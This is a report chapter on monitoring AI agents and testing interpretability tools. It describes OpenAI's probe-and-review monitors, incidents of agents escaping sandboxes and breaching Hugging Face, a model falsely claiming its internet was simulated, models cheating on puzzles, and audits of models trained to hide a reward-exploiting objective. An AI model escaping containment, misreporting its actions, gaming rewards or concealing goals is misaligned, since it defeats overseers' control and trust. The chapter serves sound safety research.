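### From an alarm to a person

OpenAI sets its probes this way in a system it described on 29 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* sets out four layers:

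1. Probes screen the activity of AI agents and accept some false alarms in order to miss as little as possible.
2. A language model reads what they flag, including the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can run code in an isolated environment. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents that may need someone to step in, and another for behaviour that alignment researchers should study.
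4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

The fourth layer helps because an agent's transcript may be a poor record of what it did. For instance, a network log would have shown that Mythos 5 was using the real internet when it claimed its internet was simulated.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, it does so because it is still testing whether the probes catch unknown kinds of misbehaviour. In the example of a million sessions, this would add about 45,600 reviews and include roughly three of the 60 bad sessions that the probe missed. If the reviewer recognises the bad sessions in the sample, multiplying their number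 by 20 gives an estimate of how many the probe missed. If the probes missed every case of a failure that occurred 50 times, the sample would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one, but it would have only a 5 per cent chance of including a disaster that happened once.

OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs and its staff's use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the language model, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit gives "the sensitivity of the probes" as the reason, which could mean that they raise too many false alarms or that they miss too much. False alarms are an unlikely reason, because without the probes the language model has to review everything. OpenAI more likely doesn't yet trust the probes to catch enough where a miss would be most serious.

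This affects how much of OpenAI's results can be attributed to the probes. In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the incident three minutes later. If that run went through the system as OpenAI described it in October, the monitoring language model detected the escape without help from a probe.

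OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation. The current system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. In the real incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours later. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of OpenAI's replay. The replay also used an attack that OpenAI had studied closely while improving the system.

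OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the July evaluations, so their accuracy made no difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

### From an alarm to a test

When staff confirm an alarm, they can repair the immediate damage and then add the case to the tests for later versions. *AI agent tradeoffs* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, gives a small example. A developer had built an agent to help people plan conference visits. When he asked it about famous speakers, its answer listed Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and a person who doesn't exist, with an emphatic claim that the names came from the official data.

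The agent's log showed that it had used a tool, so the answer seemed to have a source. The developer had to open the tool's output to find that it listed conference tracks and no speakers. He proposes a test that fails whenever the agent names someone who appears in neither the tool's output nor the speaker database. The test doesn't need a language model as judge and could run on every new version, but he admits that nobody would think to write it before seeing the failure.

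A team can also use confirmed alarms to improve the probe, but if it retrains the probe only on flagged sessions, the training data will leave out the bad sessions the probe missed. A random sample like OpenAI's helps correct this. So can searches that don't depend on the probe, such as OpenAI's search for conversations in which users become unhappy.

Using the alarms to train the model is riskier. On 5 November 2026, Goodfire presented a method that uses probes to penalise cheating during training. In one experiment, Booth reports, models were given maths puzzles and told not to open a file containing the answers. Under ordinary training, they learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces this behaviour, but has so far tried it only on models about a three-hundredth the size of the largest ones. A developer that trained a model this way would need other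 evidence that the cheating had stopped, since the model might have learned to evade the probes.

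## Learning new facts from what a model has learned

Most of the tools described so far are for finding things a model has learned wrongly, but a model trained on a large dataset may also have learned something true that people have missed. Suppose a network can identify from blood samples who has a disease, and doctors can't explain how. Either the blood contains a pattern that doctors don't know about, or the network is using an accidental correlation in the data.

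Convincing knowledge discovery, the search for such patterns, takes five steps:

1. Show that the model predicts well on new data, since explaining a poor model mostly explains its mistakes.
2. Extract the pattern behind the predictions, for example with attribution or an SAE.
3. Rule out artefacts, which are patterns that come from the way someone collected the data.
4. State the pattern without the model, as a rule that other people can apply.
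5. Test the rule on independent data.

For the third step, Leap Labs' *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* recommends repeating the analysis with different data subsets, models and settings, and comparing several interpretation methods. Ideally, researchers first try the whole procedure on synthetic data whose true pattern they know. These checks expose unstable explanations, but they are less help with an artefact that runs through the whole dataset, because every model trained on any part of the data could learn it.

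### An objection from 2023

When Leap Labs announced its plans in 2023, a commenter doubted that this kind of discovery worked. The commenter knew of hardly any useful knowledge about a subject that had come from interpreting deep networks. Deep learning had helped find new algorithms for multiplying matrices, but the commenter didn't really consider that interpretability.

The company's founder replied that deep networks learn complex patterns in datasets too large for people to make sense of, so people can learn about the data by interpreting the network. One of the founder's three examples was DeepMind's work with mathematicians. In the part on knots, a network predicted one property of a knot from its geometry, attribution identified the few quantities that mattered most to the prediction, and the mathematicians proved a theorem relating them to that property.

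The knot theorem answers the objection well, but it is an unusual case because a proof makes the fifth step unnecessary. Most sciences can't prove their findings, so they need new data to test them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player, so it passes the first step. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that people don't use.

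Before AlphaZero moves, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers recorded the activations $z_t^+$ at each position $t$ of the continuation it preferred, and $z_t^-$ for one it rated lower. They then looked for a direction $v$ with few non-zero entries that satisfied

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Such a direction represents something the better plan has more of, and nobody has to name it beforehand. To avoid elementary ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

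Two filters followed. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves, was trained on example positions and then tested on new ones. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original ones. An idea that strong players know but seldom get to use could still pass the second filter.

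Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
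|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. (The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The result may still be significant, but much less clearly.

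The larger problem is the lack of a control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the surprising move tends to be right in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for surprising moves routinely. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. The researchers made that comparison with the student network, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

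The fourth step is also incomplete, as one of the concepts shows. In the first puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it. The advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same plan loses. In another puzzle for this concept, White prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice near its own king. A grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterward. But the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common, so they can teach the concept by example but can't write it down. Other groups will also find it hard to repeat the work, since AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

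### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's study got further with the fourth step. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments. It then used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's from a blood sample. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) reports that the classifier performs about as well as the leading protein tests, and explains how Goodfire investigated what the classifier relies on.

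Goodfire expected the answer to be methylation, the pattern of chemical tags on DNA, which earlier research had linked to the disease. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the activations, but that didn't show which one the classifier used. So Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and ranked the features by gradient attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

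The length of a DNA fragment could carry information about disease. DNA in a cell wraps around clusters of proteins, and the stretch around one cluster, together with a connecting piece, is about 167 base pairs long. Shorter fragments may come from cells in which this packaging has gone wrong.

To describe the pattern without using Pleiades, Goodfire fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, to fragment lengths alone. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidates. It then resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 measures selected in at least 90 of the samples. Another laboratory could calculate these measures without access to Pleiades.

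The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them with Alzheimer's. Goodfire tested the rule on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
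|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With so few people, the length rule's accuracy could be anywhere from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. Its interval also overlaps methylation's, so the claim that length generalises better is plausible but unproven. Resampling can't fix this, because all 100 samples came from the same 81 people and shared whatever was peculiar about them.

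Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. It reduced this risk by ranking the measures within each person, which removes some differences between batches. Testing a second cohort also reduces the risk, since an artefact would have to occur in both. The classifier that combined all three kinds of information scored only 0.51 on data from Parkinson's patients. Goodfire suggests this is because the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned an artefact of the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too.

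Nobody had replicated the finding when Goodfire published it, though larger tests were under way. The post calls the work an early proof of concept. That description fits the evidence better than the one in Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page for prospective customers, which calls the finding "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

Cancer researchers already used fragment length, so somebody could have tried it on Alzheimer's without looking inside a model. Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning it helped researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first. This is a modest claim, but such triage could save a laboratory a lot of work.

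### Automating the search

Leap Labs built its Discovery Engine to do most of this automatically for tables of data. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade et al., 2025) describes how the system cleans a table, trains several kinds of model and selects the best. The system then extracts patterns, each a set of conditions on a few input variables under which the outcome changes. In one pattern, concrete was weaker when it contained little blast-furnace slag and had a certain ratio of gravel and sand to cement.

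The system labels a pattern a "discovery" if the available data support it and a "hypothesis" if the model is extrapolating. A language model compares the supported patterns with the scientific literature only after this check, so earlier publications can't influence the search. The company says a few hundred samples are enough. It keeps the extraction algorithms proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the second step.

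One test used blood results from an earlier study of hepatitis C. The Discovery Engine's model was right 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the original model, although its AUROC was slightly lower. The Discovery Engine also found a pattern in two liver enzymes, AST and ALP. Patients were much more likely to have hepatitis C if their AST was in the top fifth and their ALP was between 50 and 66 units per litre. The combination might be new, because ALP in that range alone was linked to a lower risk, and earlier work had linked the disease only to ALP above 120.

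However, the validation is weak. The p-value comes from comparing patients who meet the conditions with the whole sample. High AST is a known sign of hepatitis C, so a group with high AST would differ from the whole sample even if ALP made no difference. The useful comparison is between patients with high AST whose ALP falls inside the range and those whose ALP falls outside it. The system also found the pattern by searching the same dataset, so the pattern could be due to chance, as with slices that look bad by chance. Foxabbott and colleagues report no test on new patients.

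Their result for concrete raises a doubt about the first step. The Discovery Engine's error in predicting strength was 0.28, while the original study's was 3.26 megapascals. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that their network captures more complex relationships, and they use the improvement to explain why it relies on different variables. But the system rescales data automatically, so 0.28 may not be in megapascals. If it is in standard deviations, and one standard deviation was 15 megapascals, the error would be 4.2 megapascals, which is worse than the original. They don't discuss this possibility, and a tenfold improvement needs an explanation before anyone draws conclusions about concrete from the model.

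The company has also worked with biologists. Faizi, Mehta and colleagues, in *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization*, a 2025 preprint, studied the roots of thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories. Roots have to carry water and nutrients over short routes, but a network with short routes takes more material to grow. The researchers described each plant's compromise by the value of $\alpha$ in

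$$\alpha\,(\text{total root length})+(1-\alpha)\,(\text{travel distance}).$$

A plant with an $\alpha$ near 0 favours short routes, and one with an $\alpha$ near 1 saves material. The Discovery Engine analysed data from 27 growing conditions and mutations, and picked out the plant's stage of growth, one combination of mutations and the supply of manganese. The biologists had already measured the effect of growth stage in daily photographs, so that result was a check on the system. Manganese is the more interesting finding because no other nutrient had the same influence. Growing new plants at several manganese levels and measuring $\alpha$ again would test it.

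In a conference listing, Leap Laboratories advertises a combination of genotype and nutrients that "dramatically improves root structures". But Faizi and colleagues describe a shift in a trade-off, in which a plant does better on transport and worse on growth, or the reverse. Whether that is an improvement depends on the soil, and the plant studied, thale cress, isn't a crop.

### Recovering what people already know

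Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, some of them from Goodfire, examined it with an SAE and found features that mostly matched known biology, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. Similarly, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the activations of a network trained without human games.

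Results like these are useful as a kind of positive control. If a method can't find gene boundaries in a model that has learned them, researchers have little reason to trust it when it finds something unfamiliar. But the results aren't discoveries, because researchers could recognise the features only by comparing them with facts they already knew. New biology would have to be among the features that match nothing known, but so would noise, and researchers need experiments to tell the two apart.

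The later cases only partly answer the 2023 objection. Researchers have since extracted patterns that surprised experts, including a chess idea that a world champion called "not natural" and a blood signal that Goodfire hadn't expected. But the published results for chess, Alzheimer's, hepatitis C and plant roots don't include confirmation by an independent group, and the knot theorem is still the strongest example.

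### When the pattern turns out to be a shortcut

A team looking for a bug and a team looking for a discovery do the same work up to the third step. For example, the X-ray model relied on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung. A researcher who knew nothing about medicine might report that a tube in the chest is a new sign of the condition. A doctor shown the same pattern would recognise the tube as the treatment and classify the pattern as a shortcut, and the team would repair the model.

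Fragment length may track Alzheimer's disease itself, in which case Prima Mente has a biomarker. It may instead track how a clinic stored its samples, in which case the company has found a fault in its classifier before using it on patients. The analysis is useful either way, which makes it easier to justify than a search for discoveries alone.

Testing on independent data isn't enough to rule out a shortcut. Other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a model that relies on drains would pass the fifth step there too. To expose the shortcut, a team has to test the model where drains don't predict the diagnosis, for example on untreated patients or on data balanced for drains. For fragment length, a laboratory could split each person's blood sample, store the halves differently and see whether the classifier's scores change.

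### Who can expect discoveries

Prima Mente is close to the ideal case. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente trains its own models, runs a laboratory that can test their predictions, and conducts clinical trials. It therefore has the weights, people who can tell a plausible mechanism from an artefact, and a way to carry out the fifth step. Drug companies, research hospitals, and materials laboratories may be in a similar position if they have models that predict something their experts can't yet explain.

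A group with only a few hundred rows of data can run an automated search cheaply, but unless it can collect more data, it will learn little because it can't tell which of the patterns it finds are real. Groups without their own model can still use published results. For example, Goodfire offers an open database of predictions for the 4.2 million human genetic variants in ClinVar, a public archive, though these predictions also need confirmation.

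Most companies are unlikely to learn new facts from their models. If a shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, its own records already contain anything the model could reveal about them, and if it rents the model, it can't see the activations. A bank might learn something about its borrowers from a credit model, but SHAP values or a simple table would often reveal the same thing at lower cost. For these companies, the reason to use interpretability is to find and fix failures.

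## Testing the interpretability tools themselves

When developers use an interpretability tool to decide whether to release a model, the tool's errors can block a good model or let a bad one through. These tools are hard to test because nobody knows exactly what a model has learned, so researchers set up tests in which they know at least part of the right answer. They randomise the model so that there is nothing left to explain, plant a fault in it, compare the tool with a simpler method on the same task, or give the tool to an investigator who has to solve a whole case.

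### Explaining a network with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map explains an image classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. A network with a random output layer can only guess, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal.

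Maps made with plain gradients or a method called Grad-CAM did change. Maps made with guided backpropagation barely changed until the researchers had randomised the lowest layers too. The map for a photograph of a bird still traced the bird's outline, much as an edge detector would without using the classifier at all. The map was so sharp that a user could easily have found it convincing.

Failing this test is a good reason to reject a tool, but passing it proves little, because uninformative, noise-like maps can also score well, as Binder and colleagues pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). They also found that strong activations in the lower layers tend to keep influencing the output after the upper layers are randomized, so even a good map should keep some resemblance to the original.

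SAEs need a similar check. An SAE trained on a language model with random weights can also produce features that are easy to describe, possibly because random layers partly preserve the structure of the text. A feature for French words might then reflect only that French words tend to occur together. A team can train a second SAE on a randomised copy of its model and see how much worse the features are. This takes about as much compute as training the real SAE, so it makes sense to do it once for each method and not for every version of the model.

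### Planted faults that nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained dog-breed classifiers with known faults. One classifier had learned from photographs in which the background indicated the breed. Saliency maps revealed that it relied on the background. But when participants were asked to identify the faulty models, they relied mainly on the models' predictions and made little use of the maps.

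A later study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), made the task harder by assuming that the user didn't know which cue to look for. The researchers planted cues in medical images and dog photographs, then tried attribution maps, scores for named concepts, and rankings of training examples. These methods were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially if it didn't stand out in the image, as with a blurred background. The attribution maps also raised false alarms about models that didn't rely on any planted cue.

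Testing for a suspected fault is much easier than finding an unsuspected one. A doctor who suspects that the pneumothorax model relies on chest drains can compare its maps for X-rays with and without a drain. Without that suspicion, the doctor would have to notice something odd in a sample of maps, few of which may show drains. The results for image classifiers may not apply to newer tools for language models, but they show that a test of a tool has to include the person who will read its output.

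### Simpler methods on the same job

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The detection task is to recognise whether a text contains a concept, and the steering task is to make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with any rating of 0 gets 0.

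| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, a low-cost form) | Not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means, about the simplest white-box method, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the SAE on both tasks, but asking the model to include the concept worked far better for steering. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites AxBench in arguing that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives.

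Part of the gap arose because AxBench chose SAE features by their labels, which describe the texts that activate them. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the features, detection rose to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that a feature can respond strongly to a concept and still have little effect on the output. Filtering out such features made SAE steering two to three times as effective. Tripling the SAE steering score of 0.165 would still give only about 0.5, so a team that only wants to change a model's behaviour should try a prompt first.

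Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The task was to detect harmful requests, including kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe limited to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

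*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) responds to results like these by arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. The toxic persona feature OpenAI found in GPT-4o is a good example. But people can also discover such concepts by reading transcripts or having a language model read them, so an SAE used for discovery should have to beat those methods.

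### Audits of a model with a hidden objective

An auditing benchmark makes that comparison possible. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model trained to exploit the errors of reward models, the scoring systems used in reinforcement learning. Some of the model's training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason. Three of the four teams that audited it found the objective. The fourth had no access to the weights or the training data.

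Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this case, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, to an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied the agent's tools, which included conversation with the model, an SAE, a search of the training data, and an NLA (which describes activations in words). To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just notice a preference for chocolate.

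Agents with the NLA could find this root cause without access to any training data, which the researchers hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in any set-up. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

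The NLA added nothing to black-box methods when the agent had access to only the pretraining data. That data contained the invented study, and the agent often found it almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents did worse with all the training data, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, but mainly helped them see what those behaviours had in common.

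The set-up favoured the NLA in two ways. First, the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs two thirds of the way through, the depth they used for their other evaluations, the explanations mentioned specific biases but not reward models. A team auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought an earlier grader had undervalued. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, but they had adjusted it until it agreed with those marks.

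*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its investigating agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those in which another model generated varied prompts for the target. White-box tools sometimes helped. Some tools that did well when tested on their own didn't improve the agent's results, so a team should test a tool with the person or agent that will use it.

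### Why natural faults may be harder to find

People usually plant faults that they can describe in a sentence and that occur often enough to measure. A natural failure may have several causes and appear once in a million conversations. The Haiku model was also trained on documents that named and explained its fault, so it already had a concept for the NLA to put into words. A model that learns a bad behaviour from a faulty reward may never have been trained on a description of it. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents about their hidden behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

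Planting the fault can also leave traces that natural training wouldn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject and found that their activations differed even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Steering a model with this difference made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. A tool that detects these traces could therefore do very well on planted faults but miss a fault that developed gradually in a long training run.

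A tool that can't find an easy planted fault probably won't find a hard natural one either, so these tests are still useful for rejecting tools. To learn more, a team can look for natural cases where part of the answer is known. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and it did so in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long, but the NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to where the model had written it.

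Where there was no known answer to check the NLA against, the researchers compared it with a different method. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An analysis based on SAE features and gradients also found the earlier answer and showed that it influenced the final one more than the tool's result did. Agreement between two methods is good evidence as long as they don't share a weakness.

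### The dispute over single neurons

SAEs are popular largely because researchers believed that single neurons respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish that belief, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. He revisits a famous neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

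Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent aren't yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For instance, one neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

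In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* also used a stricter measure, by which just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons were interpretable, or about 0.3 per cent. As thezvi points out, the 1.7 per cent figure and the later 90 per cent figure aren't directly comparable. Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, and Hindustan Times reports that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

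Because the model is the same, the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Sampling error accounts for only about 4 points either way. The 2023 project scored an explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations, which is a harder test than asking whether the neuron has one main meaning. Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

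He also doubts that explaining neurons one by one can guarantee a complete understanding. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many to check by hand, and a harmful computation might involve hundreds of neurons rather than two.

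The best answer to the complaint about loose definitions is to test whether a description predicts anything. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire did this with another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This applied to strong activations, which the descriptions fit best.

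Random text is an easy comparison, though. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description as vague as "American places" would separate most of the passages that activate it from random text, but would miss the ones about tornadoes. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that the model relies mostly on the strong ones. But average loss can hide rare failures too, and they accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

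Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026) wrote *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* in an Anthropic fellowship programme. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, but reading any one of them wouldn't reveal the whole mechanism.

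If Cammarata is right, a team investigating an unknown failure could start with the model's own neurons. It wouldn't have to spend hundreds of GPU-hours collecting activations for an SAE, and it wouldn't lose any of the computation to reconstruction error. It would still need descriptions of a very large number of neurons and would have to check those descriptions after fine-tuning. For a known failure with labelled examples, a probe would remain the obvious choice. Teams could therefore try analysing neurons directly, but they have no reason yet to discard the tools that work.

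### A qualification procedure

A team can combine these tests into a procedure that a tool must pass before it can block a release:

1. **Baseline.** Write down the job, such as finding the cause of a failure within a day, and give the same job to the simplest rival. For detection this could be a plain probe, and for an investigation it could be a language model reading transcripts. Orgad and colleagues recommend that a method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings and random seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact. Run the tool on a randomised copy of the model as well, and reject it if the explanations look much the same.
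2. **Planted fault.** Have one group plant faults and another look for them. Use several training methods, mix in ordinary data to avoid obvious traces, and include copies of the model with no planted fault. Finding 8 faults out of 10 sounds good, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent. Even if the tool raises no false alarms on 20 clean copies, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 per cent.
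3. **Fresh data.** Fix the tool's layer, threshold and other settings, then test it on data that played no part in choosing them. Include natural failures whose cause the team has already established by other means. OpenAI could use the goblins, for example, and see whether the tool leads an investigator who hasn't heard of them to the Nerdy reward.
4. **Repetition after each model update.** Rerun the tool on its fixed set of labelled texts for every new version, and plant new faults after a major round of training or whenever the tool itself changes.

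The team should set the pass marks before it sees any results. It can still use a tool that falls short to generate hypotheses for people to check, but it shouldn't use that tool to decide whether to release a model until the tool passes again.

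## Costs, benefits and barriers for machine-learning teams

A qualification procedure like this takes staff time before the tool finds any faults. How willing a team is to spend that time depends partly on how it already deals with faults, and several groups of researchers have asked engineers how they do this.

### How engineers handle failures now

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). The engineers were responsible for models in production, in products ranging from chatbots to self-driving cars. A longer paper, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), analyses the same 18 interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the first paper's findings. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

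Most of these engineers were already looking for failure modes, largely by hand. Ten of the 18 described adding failures from live use to their test data. At one small language-technology company, three people met weekly to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected more examples like them. A manager in banking sorted errors into categories and built a test set for each category where the model did badly. Slice discovery would speed up work that these teams already value, so it should be easier to introduce than a tool for reading activations.

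The engineers paid less attention to causes. The language company's model kept making mistakes about the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabelling the data, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Another team's customer-support model tended to invent opening hours, so the team hid any suggested reply that contained a time. Filters like these accumulate, and one engineer thought removing them was too risky even after the model had improved. Still, teams have to weigh diagnosing a model's internals against a fix that takes a few lines of code.

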